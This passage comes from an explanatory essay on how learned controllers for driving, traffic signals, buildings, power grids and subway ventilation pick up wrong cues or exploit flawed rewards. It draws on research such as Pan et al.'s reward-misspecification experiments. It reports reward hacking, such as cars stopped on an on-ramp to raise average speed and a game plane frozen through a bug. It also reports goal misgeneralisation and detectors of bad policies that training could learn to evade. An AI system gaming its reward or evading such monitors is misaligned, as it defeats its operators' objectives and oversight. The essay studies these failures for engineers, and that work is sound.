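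Two more rules fit the training data equally well. One runs the fans fast if the platform is full or the kiosk is open, and the other runs them fast only if both are true. The number of such rules grows quickly with the number of inputs. If four yes-or-no inputs always agree in training, only 2 of their 16 combinations appear in the data. A rule can give either output for each of the other 14, so 2¹⁴ = 16,384 rules fit the data perfectly.

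Shah, Varma and colleagues point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that the rule a network learns depends on chance and on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to find some kinds of rule before others. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrate such a bias in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They rewarded a simulated mouse for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, but the mouse went for the yellow gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour cues that are simpler than the real goal or that turn up more often. An open shutter in a fixed place is probably a simpler pattern than a crowd.

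Chance can strongly affect what a controller learns. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained two simulated drivers on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed. One tended to rear-end other vehicles, while the other kept stopping when there was no threat.

If the proper signal is noisy, training can actively favour the wrong cue. Suppose the fan controller misjudges the crowd on 5% of occasions, while the kiosk fails to match the crowd on only 2%, and the two kinds of error are independent. If full and empty platforms are equally common, then whenever the two signals disagree, the odds that the kiosk is right are

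(0.98 × 0.05) / (0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6 to 1.

The best policy for these data therefore always follows the kiosk. Training longer, or on more data of the same kind, would only bring the controller closer to that policy.

### The brake light

Imitation learning trains a controller on recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the controller learns to predict the expert's action from the observations at that moment. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a car whose camera sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. A network trained on the full image learns to brake when the light is on, while an identical network that cannot see the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians. Both predict the expert's recorded actions well, but only the network that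 cannot see the dashboard drives well.

Suppose a one-minute recording has ten frames a second, the driver brakes once for three seconds, and the light turns on and off one frame late. The rule "brake if the light is on" scores well because it is right in 598 of the 600 frames. It is wrong only in the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends. On the road, the same rule never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes.

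*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) treats the mistake as a confusion between observing the light and setting it. In the invented minute, the driver is braking in 29 of the 30 frames that show the light on, or 97%. If someone switched the light on at random moments, the driver would be braking in about 5% of them, the same as at any other time. The driver brakes because of a hazard ahead, which *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) models as a hidden cause of both the braking and the light.

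De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on MountainCar (in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill), a simulated hopping robot, and three Atari games. For each task, they trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also gave one network the expert's previous action, as an extra number or, in the Atari games, as a symbol drawn on the screen. Both networks predicted the expert's actions in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. The network without the extra input approached the expert's performance as the number of demonstrations grew, while the other needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input played worse even though it predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

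Giving the imitator more information made it worse because it could then learn policies that fit the expert's recordings but fail in use. In MountainCar, the expert's previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about its next action, compared with 0.707 and 0.377 bits for the two inputs the expert used. But the previous action was informative only because the expert had chosen it. When the imitator takes over, that input contains its own previous action, so any mistake affects its next choice.

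Wang and colleagues had earlier trained driving policies in a near-photorealistic video game, with and without a history of the car's recent positions. Their experiment, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, shows the same pattern without a planted cue.

| | With history | Without history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error on held-out recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
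| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The collision counts varied widely, but all three measures of driving favour the policy that predicted the recordings less well.

De Haan and colleagues propose experiments as a remedy. During training, they hide a random subset of the inputs from the network and give it a code marking which ones are hidden, so that one network learns a policy for every subset. They then run some of these policies in the environment and use the total reward from each run to estimate which inputs help. Alternatively, they ask the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagree most. On MountainCar and the hopping robot, running the policies identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. A rival method that matches whole trajectories needed about 1,500 runs on the hopping robot.

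Statistics on the recordings could not have replaced these runs. A standard test for causes checks whether an input still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, every input carried almost none, and the previous action carried slightly more (0.027 bits) than the true causes (0.013 and 0.019). The true causes added so little because they followed from the previous state and action.

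The method needs inputs that separate causes from other cues, and its performance dropped when de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's inputs together. They tested the method only on tasks where they had planted the cue themselves. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, and running the policies means letting bad ones fail, which an operator can accept in a simulator but not on a crowded platform.

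### Drivers that repeat their last action

Codevilla and colleagues found a natural version of the problem in CARLA, a driving simulator. Their policies received a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command. In the training recordings, a stopped car is nearly always still stopped a moment later, so low speed predicts "do not accelerate" whatever the traffic light shows. Some of the trained cars stopped and never moved again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

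More training data could make the problem worse. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather and no traffic, a policy trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips and ran out of time on 4%, while one trained on 100 hours completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. Codevilla and colleagues attribute such losses to the variety of the data growing more slowly than its volume. But in the same town under familiar weather, the 100-hour policy completed slightly more trips than the 10-hour policy (72% against 66%).

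Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the problem, because it encourages the network to use visual cues such as a clear road ahead. In the unfamiliar town and weather without traffic, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%, though some cars still froze.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces many such failures to a policy that infers the expert's last action from recent observations and repeats it. When a driver waits at a red light and then sets off, repeating the last action predicts the driver's behavior correctly except at the moment of setting off, but a car that followed this rule would never move. Wen and colleagues expect the problem when consecutive expert actions are strongly correlated and past actions are easy to recover from the observations. Ventilation records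 could easily meet both conditions. If an operator changes the fan speed six times a day, repeating the last setting is correct for 99.6% of minutes.

Wen and colleagues tested for copying by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. In all six of their simulated robot tasks, the imitator's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For the hopping robot, the prediction error was about eight times smaller for the imitator than for the expert. Some simulated cheetahs never started to move.

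One remedy adds a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the policy's internal representation. The policy trains against this network, so it learns to discard information about the previous action that is irrelevant to the next one. The second network alone raised the hopping robot's reward from 293 to 683, and also limiting the information that the policy can pass on raised it to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert. Adding the second network alone also increased the policy's error in predicting the expert on held-out data about tenfold, so choosing between policies by that error would have favored the one with the lower reward.

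Removing history altogether is not a general solution. In five of the six tasks, imitators with history still did better than those that saw only the present, because a single observation does not give velocities. Wen and colleagues had not yet found a significant improvement in tasks with image inputs.

Driving researchers were still working on the problem in 2025 and 2026. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) cites a finding that a simple network using the car's own motion could outperform elaborate planners. A benchmark that such a network wins cannot show whether the other planners use the view of the road well. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the shortcut to planners' direct access to the car's motion, and proposes processing motion and scene in separate branches. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) reviews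 other remedies, including randomly dropping past motion during training.

Adding language models to planners has made it harder to determine whether they rely on shortcuts. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether the resulting improvements come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts in the language, and standard driving metrics cannot distinguish between the two. The paper still considers shortcut learning an open challenge.

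*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* also found that a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning adapted better than imitation alone. A plausible reason is that a car that waits for its own brake light before braking will crash when it drives itself in training, and so lose reward. But this helps only if training includes situations where the brake light doesn't match the need to brake.

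### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning on 100,000 generated levels and rewarded it only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong goal, even though the reward had been correct throughout.

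Langosco and colleagues then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further.

A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how weak this signal was. Its standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of those coins were already on the agent's path. If running right collects about 55% of misplaced coins, then a "run right" policy misses only about 0.9% of the available reward when 2% of levels have misplaced coins. That difference was apparently enough for training to separate the two policies.

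Some variation in the training data is not always enough to teach the right cue. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese anywhere within a region around that corner during training, the mouse still used location as its cue until the region was quite large. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on 25-step games in which it could collect apples or shields against monsters. Only apples earned a reward, so the data could in principle have taught it the difference. But monsters were almost always present in those 25 steps, and in longer games the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, fixed this.

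The CoinRun agent's actor and critic learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward, so looking inside the agent did not reliably reveal its goal either. The critic, which estimated future reward, gave its highest values near the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the actor, which chose the moves, walked through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, leaving the area the critic valued most.

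Shah and colleagues require that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new conditions with little extra tuning. One of their examples is an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of skill. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skilfully. It kept incurring penalties that it could observe, and did worse than an agent moving at random would have.

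A controller can also bring about the new conditions itself. In another of their simulations, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cleared the whole forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing. When the simulation set no minimum rate of regrowth, the trees never came back.

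The evidence from larger models is more limited. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic, each requiring it to ask for exactly two unknown values. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked for the value of 6. Size alone did not remove the ambiguity, but the model learned the pattern from a prompt and was not controlling a system. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of systems built on language models, finds that scoring intermediate reasoning steps helps mainly in mathematics. It notes that this evidence does not show that the method would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task.

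There is some evidence that the problem can be avoided. *CoinRun* reports that an agent trained with its proposed method learned to go for the coin after further experience of levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward information there. If that result extends to real controllers, operators could use records from new conditions without scoring them first.

### Is this Goodhart's law?

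Goodhart's 1975 sentence described an observed regularity that collapses under pressure for control, and the brake light fits it closely. In the recordings, the light and the braking nearly always go together. A controller that brakes only when the light is on never brakes first, so the light stays off, and relying on the regularity destroys it. The kiosk and the coin fit less well. The kiosk owner would have taken her holiday no matter who ran the fans, and the researchers moved the coin. In those cases, relying on the cue did not cause the regularity to fail, but it made the failure harmful.

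The argument against calling this Goodhart's law is the same as for the subway clock. No part of training selected for brake lights or open kiosks, so optimisation did not cause the collapse. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by how the system scores on its training reward. A system with a misspecified reward behaves badly but still scores well, whereas one with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly.

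Imitation learning blurs the distinction between a proxy objective and a proxy cue, because predicting an expert is a proxy objective for doing the task well. An engineer who chose between Wang and colleagues' two policies by prediction error would pick the one that crashed more. That choice can fairly be called an example of Goodhart's law, because it optimises a measure at the expense of the true objective. CoinRun's reward did not have this fault. "Goodhart's law" is therefore best used for the choice of score, and "proxy cue" for the input that the policy relies on.

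An engineer can counter a Goodhart effect by rewriting the objective or optimising it less, but neither would reliably remove the kiosk policy, which already has a perfect score on a perfect objective. Keeping the controller close to a baseline policy does not help either if the engineer measures closeness on old records, because the brake-light rule matches the driver in 598 of 600 frames. The engineer has to either add training situations where the cue or the need occurs without the other, or remove the controller's access to the cue.

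After a failure, the engineer can start by calculating the training objective's score for the period when it happened. If the score stayed high while the air got worse, the objective is at fault. If the score fell too, the objective reflected the problem, and the engineer should check whether the controller learned a wrong cue or simply lacks skill.

This check can mislead when both faults are present, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes is possible. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes reward functions trained on people's preferences between robot behaviours. In three robot tasks, these functions learned the wrong cues even with large numbers of comparisons. If a reward function for the fans had learned to rely on the kiosk, the score would stay high during the owner's holiday while the air on the platform went stale. The engineer would need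 a separate measurement of the air to discover either fault, and would then have to correct both the reward and the policy.

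## What have experiments with simulated infrastructure found?

In a simulator, researchers can calculate the true objective as well as the proxy, while the operator of a real road or station often cannot. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested nine deliberately flawed proxies in four simulated environments. They trained controllers with networks of different sizes on each proxy, then scored them on the true reward.

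### The car that never merges

The clearest case is a simulated highway with an on-ramp. Most of the cars follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The learned controller drives the rest. It observes the position and speed of each car it drives and of that car's immediate neighbours, and sets the car's acceleration.

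The true reward favours short commutes and little acceleration. The proxy replaces commute time with the average speed of all the cars. Small networks trained on this proxy merged their cars onto the highway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. The cars on the highway no longer had to make room, so the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped cars never arrived.

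An example with invented numbers shows why stopping on the ramp is rewarded. Suppose 19 cars are on a 1,200-metre stretch of highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all 20 drive at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other 19 drive at 24 metres per second.

| | Car merges | Car stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average speed (m/s) | 20 | 22.8 |
| Trip time of the other 19 (s) | 60 | 50 |
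| Trip time of the ramp car (s) | 60 | 600 (end of the run) |
| Average trip time (s) | 60 | 77.5 |

Stopping one car raises the average speed whenever the n other cars speed up by more than a fraction 1/n, which is about 5% here. The stopped car's speed counts as zero however long it waits, while its trip time can grow without limit.

### Nine flawed proxies

The other three environments are a pandemic, a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. In the pandemic simulation, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the controller receives daily test results and can tighten, loosen or maintain social distancing. The diabetes controller reads a noisy glucose monitor every five minutes and sets the insulin dose. The Riverraid controller receives the screen image and flies a plane.

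Pan and colleagues sort their proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right things in the wrong proportions. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as speed instead of commute time. A proxy with an error of scope measures the right quantity over too small an area, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

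| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed for commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
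| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses medical risk for cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, only one of which was among the four misweighted proxies; the other four were among the remaining five. Nine hand-picked cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that engineers should worry more about what a reward measures than about its exact weights.

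The count of five failures could be too high or too low. In the pandemic case, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of infection. In the glucose case, larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but used so much more insulin that treatment cost more overall, at $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. The "true" reward there is the expected cost to a poorer patient, and a patient who cared more about avoiding emergencies would call the same change an improvement. The count may also miss a failure, because the table lists the misweighted Riverraid proxy as harmless, yet longer training on a proxy with what seems to be the same fault first raised the true reward and then lowered it. The traffic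 failures don't depend on such choices, since almost anyone would count leaving a car on the ramp as a failure.

### What a more capable controller does differently

To vary capability, Pan and colleagues mainly changed the size of the networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand depending on the environment. As networks grew, the proxy reward generally rose and the true reward generally fell. They also varied three other things, each in one environment:

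- Training time, in Riverraid, with the rise and fall just described.
- The precision of actions, in traffic. They rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy reward roughly constant and lowered the true reward.
- The quality of observations, in the pandemic. Testing more of the population had no clear effect on the proxy reward and slightly lowered the true reward.

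The last two results are a problem for an operator who monitors only the proxy, because better actuators or sensors could make the service worse without changing the score.

In four of the five failures, the true reward dropped suddenly at some network size, and the controller's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. Each point on their curves is a separately trained network, so the shift occurs between one controller and a larger one. An operator would be most likely to encounter it after switching to a larger controller, and good results from the smaller ones would have given little warning.

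Checking beforehand whether the proxy correlates with the true reward would have helped only sometimes. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs for a controller early in training and for one at its highest proxy reward. Among the cases they checked, only the speed proxy in the merging environment correlated negatively with the true reward. Other proxies had a clearly positive correlation and still led to reward hacking.

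### Detecting the change without the true reward

Pan and colleagues also tested whether an engineer could detect a bad controller without access to the true reward. They assumed the engineer has a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but which isn't the best available. A detector runs the unknown policy in the simulator and repeatedly compares the probabilities that the two policies assign to actions in the current state. The larger the difference, the more suspicious the unknown policy.

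They tried two measures of difference, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance, and summarised each run by the mean or the range of the differences. The table gives the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, which would be 50% for guessing.

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
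| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merge, misweighted | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, wrong scope | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed for commute | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, no political cost | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. The range did much better than the mean on the third and fifth tasks, perhaps because the policies in those tasks depart from the trusted policy only at a few critical moments. But an engineer would need to know which policies were bad to choose the right detector.

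Even the good figures are based on very few policies. The first task has 7 problematic policies and 3 acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so 81.0% means that the detector ranked 17 pairs correctly. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F-1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies it flags. On the first task, all three detectors reach 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging every policy.

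A more basic difficulty is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better, so distance alone cannot separate an improvement from a failure. Pan and colleagues also warn that if engineers used a detector in training, training would optimise the controller against it, so the detector would have to be robust to evasion.

### Traffic signals

Researchers have trained many controllers for traffic lights, where the true aim is usually to shorten trips. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) explains that travel time makes a poor reward because it depends on much besides the signals, and because the controller usually doesn't know where each vehicle is going. *Back to Basics* (2021) adds that a simulator can calculate average travel time only at the end of a run, and that the figure is generally not readily available outside a simulator.

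The most common substitute for travel time is queue length. If a controller counts the waiting cars every second, the sum of the counts is the total time cars spend standing still. *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) claims to prove that optimising queue length is the same as optimising travel time. *Back to Basics* accepts only that the two are approximately proportional if one ignores changes in speed.

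*Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (2020) compared several rewards and found that, when demand was high, rewarding average speed gave shorter waits than rewarding short queues. A possible reason, according to the paper, is that a queue count misses cars that are creeping forward. *Lyapunov Function Consistent Adaptive Network Signal Control with Back Pressure* (2022), for example, uses a limit of 0.1 metres per second to define a stopped vehicle, so a column crawling at walking pace would have no queue.

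Average speed was therefore the better proxy at these signals, though it was disastrous at the on-ramp, where the controller could hold a single car back indefinitely while barely lowering the average. Whether a proxy is safe depends partly on which actions the controller can take.

A signal controller may similarly leave a car waiting on a side street. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. In a hypothetical example, each waiting car adds a penalty of 1 per second, discounted by 2% per second. One car that waits forever on the side street then adds a total penalty of 1/0.02 = 50. Letting it out means stopping 20 cars on the main road for five seconds each, a penalty of about 96. The best policy for this reward therefore keeps the car waiting until enough others have joined the queue.

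*Large-scale Regional Traffic Signal Control Based on Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that could make this worse. Each road link in a region gets

- 0 if its queue q is below a lower threshold,
- −q if the queue is between the two thresholds,
- −w × q if the queue is above the upper threshold, where w is an extra weight for heavy congestion.

The extra weight directs the controller towards the worst jams, which is sensible for a whole region. But a queue below the lower threshold adds no penalty, so if that threshold were six cars, five drivers could wait indefinitely without affecting the score. This follows from the formula, but the paper does not report it. Average travel time might not reveal the problem, since five drivers hardly change a regional average. *Assessment of Reward Functions* used a more informative test that compared the variation in waiting times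 as well as their length, and the speed reward produced the smallest variation.

"Pressure" is the other popular substitute. In its simplest form, the pressure of a movement through a junction is the number of cars on the lane leading in minus the number on the lane leading out. The controller's reward is the negative of the sum of the absolute pressures, which discourages it from sending cars into a street that is already full. However, a junction with 20 cars on every lane, in and out, has zero pressure, so the controller gets the same reward as for an empty one. Balanced lanes correspond to short trips only if the junction keeps cars moving.

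Researchers disagree about whether pressure or queue length works better as a substitute. The earlier controllers PressLight and MPLight did better with pressure, but *Leveraging Queue Length and Attention Mechanisms for Enhanced Traffic Signal Control Optimization* (2022) found the reverse when the controller also observed queue lengths. One of its models did slightly better with queue length as the reward, and another family of models did significantly better. The better proxy for one simulated controller may therefore not be the better one for a controller with different inputs.

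### Comfort and energy in buildings

A controller for heating or cooling usually has to trade comfort against energy, and its reward puts a price on discomfort. Suppose that keeping a room one degree warmer always costs 3 kilowatt-hours per hour, and that the reward subtracts w for each degree below 20°C. The controller then minimises

3 × (room temperature − outdoor temperature) + w × (20 − room temperature).

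If w, the weight on the temperature shortfall, is 3.1, the controller keeps the room at exactly 20°C. If w is 2.9, lowering the temperature by a degree always saves more on heating than it adds to the shortfall penalty, so the controller turns the heating off. The controller's capability is the same in both cases, and w differs by only 6%. Squaring the shortfall removes this jump. With w = 1, the best temperature is then 18.5°C, though the occupants would still have to judge whether that is acceptable.

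The comfort term also depends on where the sensors are. Wang and Lin (2023), in *MF^2*, trained a heating controller on records from an experimental house in Beijing and reported an energy saving of 10.06% while maintaining comfort. Because the living-room sensor had failed, they judged comfort by the three bedrooms alone. This omission is less risky in their house because one temperature setting applies to every room, so the controller cannot chill the living room to warm the bedrooms. In a building with separate settings, leaving out a room would be the same kind of scope error that made Pan and colleagues' traffic controllers fail.

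Recent designs include more objectives in the reward. In *Asynchronous multi-agent reinforcement learning for coordinated control* (2026), Chen, Malkawi and colleagues combine comfort, air quality and cooling energy in one formula, which they also tried in a working office. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025), Yu, Schreck and colleagues extend the simulation by linking buildings to a model of the city's climate, because a learned controller's value depends on the climate it works in and its use may also alter the local climate. A simulator that reads outdoor temperatures from a fixed weather file cannot show the controller's effect on the climate, however good its model of the building.

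### Power grids

The French transmission operator RTE started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which entrants' programs control a simulated grid. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that the grid is simulated because reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which nobody can allow on a physical grid. The first competition, in 2019, used a small standard network called IEEE-14. The winning team used deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate the future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate.

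The true aim in the power network competitions is to supply consumers over a set period at low cost and without a blackout. According to *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021), a retrospective on the competitions, the organisers ranked entries by a standard score but let entrants design their own training rewards. Each entrant's reward was therefore a proxy for the score, which was itself a proxy for a reliable grid.

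*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) uses a reward at each step equal to a constant C minus the operating cost. C is large enough to keep the reward positive in normal operation, and the reward is zero in a blackout. The controller therefore has an incentive to avoid blackouts, because a blackout would lose it all later rewards.

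If a blackout ends the run, the controller loses the reward for all remaining steps, so the loss depends on how much time is left. Suppose the reward is 60 per step and some risky switching would add 4 to the current step's reward. With 100 steps left, a blackout forfeits about 6,000, so the switching raises the expected reward only if it adds less than 0.07% to the risk of a blackout. With 5 steps left, a blackout forfeits 300, and the limit rises to 1.3%. Consumers' need for electricity does not fall as the run nears its end. A designer can reduce the problem by training on runs of random length that the controller cannot predict, or by adding a fixed penalty for a blackout.

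The organisers used rules to address another possible exploit. Changing the connections between lines is cheap in the simulation, whereas changing the output of power stations is expensive. A controller could therefore switch lines constantly, which would wear out equipment on a real grid. The rules limit how often a controller may act on the same asset and how many actions it may take at once, and they make it wait a few hours before reconnecting a disconnected line. Organisers can set such limits without working out the right price for wear, but they have to anticipate the exploit first.

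*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) reports that evaluating the entries in the first competition led the organisers to define new baselines and scoring metrics, and that an important gap to optimal control remained. *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022) describes the fourth edition, in which the simulated grid had large amounts of renewable energy and several batteries. The organisers supplied a starting agent that combined fixed rules with a learned policy. They had noticed that agents benefited from training on well-chosen scenarios and were still investigating why.

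### Subway ventilation

The research closest to the station in *Starfish* is a South Korean study, *A deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous ventilation control system* (2019). Heo, Nam and colleagues used deep Q-learning to control a subway station's ventilation. They trained the controller in a "gray-box" model, which combines physical equations with values fitted to measurements, and based its reward on indoor air quality. Over three simulated weeks, the controller used up to 14.4% less energy and improved the air from unhealthy to acceptable on a composite air-quality index.

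A follow-up by much of the same group replaced reinforcement learning with planning. In *A proactive energy-efficient optimal ventilation system using artificial intelligent techniques*, Nam, Heo and colleagues (2020) trained networks to forecast outdoor air quality and passenger numbers for the next 24 hours, then searched for the best schedule of fan flows. They measured air quality by PM10, the concentration of particles up to 10 micrometres across. In a simulation of one Korean station, the system cut energy use by 8.68% while keeping the air healthy. This would save up to $4,217 a year for the platform, which is little compared with the risk of a serious ventilation failure.

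The forecasts of passenger numbers come from past data, so if a stopped train left a crowd on the platform at an unusual hour, the plan would not account for it. Even a reward that measured the air perfectly would not help until the next plan.

Dust is also an incomplete proxy for air quality, because ventilation can bring it in. Nam and colleagues found that PM10 on the platform correlated more strongly with outdoor air than with passengers or trains. In a hypothetical station, trains stir up 2 grams of PM10 an hour, while settling and filters remove the equivalent of all the dust in 20,000 cubic metres of air an hour. The 1,000 passengers on the platform each exhale about 19 litres of carbon dioxide an hour. If the air is well mixed, the steady levels are as follows.

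| Outdoor PM10 (µg/m³) | Fan flow (m³/h) | Platform PM10 (µg/m³) | Platform carbon dioxide (ppm) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | Keeps rising |
| 50 | 20,000 | 75 | 1,360 |
| 50 | 100,000 | 58 | 610 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 | Keeps rising |
| 200 | 20,000 | 150 | 1,360 |
| 200 | 100,000 | 183 | 610 |

On an ordinary day, more ventilation means less dust, and a controller rewarded for low PM10 also keeps carbon dioxide down. On a dusty day, more ventilation means more dust, so turning the fans off minimises both dust and energy use, the two terms of the reward. If the platform held 20,000 cubic metres of air, carbon dioxide would then rise by about 940 ppm every hour, though a real station would get some air through its tunnels and stairs. A reward that included carbon dioxide would rule this policy out, but an engineer with records only from ordinary days would have no reason to include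 it, because low dust and low carbon dioxide always went together on those days.

Most of the later work also measures particles. In *Transfer learning driven sequential forecasting and ventilation control*, Tariq, Loy-Benitez and colleagues forecast the finer PM2.5 in underground stations. In *A Machine Learning-Based Energy Management Agent for Fine Dust Concentration Control*, Kwon, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained a controller for a station's blowers and air conditioners. Nam and colleagues note that inaccurate sensor readings have hindered systems that respond to the air in real time. *Validation of Subway Indoor Air Quality (IAQ) Data Using Memory‑Augmented Autoencoders* (2025) uses neural networks to check such data.

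In Kwon and colleagues' algorithm, a neural network learns to predict dust levels from a small amount of data, and the controller then trains against that network, so every reward in training is based on a prediction. If the network underestimates dust for some unusual combination of settings, training favours that combination, just as selection among fan schedules favoured a lucky sensor reading. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a second stage of modelling in *A surrogate-assisted reinforcement learning framework for thermal comfort regulation in subway cabins*. They calibrated a detailed airflow model against full-scale measurements, fitted faster approximations to it, and trained the controller on those.

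### From the simulator to the plant

A failure in a simulator is strong evidence against a reward if the controller could do the same thing in reality. Real cars can stop on ramps, so the merging result is evidence against using average speed as a reward on any similar road. Pan and colleagues also found a failure in the game Riverraid that depended on a bug. They rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and some controllers learned to exploit a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while time kept passing. Fixing the bug would remove the exploit, but it still matters to an engineer because a controller that learned to rely on it has learned nothing about flying.

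Success in a simulator is weaker evidence because it covers only the modelled variables over the tested range. Even an accurate model may be poor for training a controller. Wang and Lin built two simulated versions of their house from its records. In both, predictions explained about 99% of the variation in room temperature. Neither of two learning methods trained properly in the first version, which covered periods with the heating on and off. Only one produced a usable controller in the second, which covered only periods with the heating on.

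Their records also lacked the temperature settings, so they used the temperature of the air returning to the heat pump instead. The simulator lets the controller choose that temperature, although in the records it was a result of the heating, the weather and the house. This confuses observing a quantity with setting it, which also caused the imitation learners' error with the brake light. A simulator can score highly for prediction and still contain this error.

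Scale is another obstacle. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that also ran tests on a 14-node case, describes the gap between such test cases and real grids as a significant challenge. For data centres, *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* cites the lack of reliable simulators as one difficulty and uses historical records combined with knowledge of the physics for training. This avoids the errors of a poor simulator but limits the evidence to conditions the plant has already been in.

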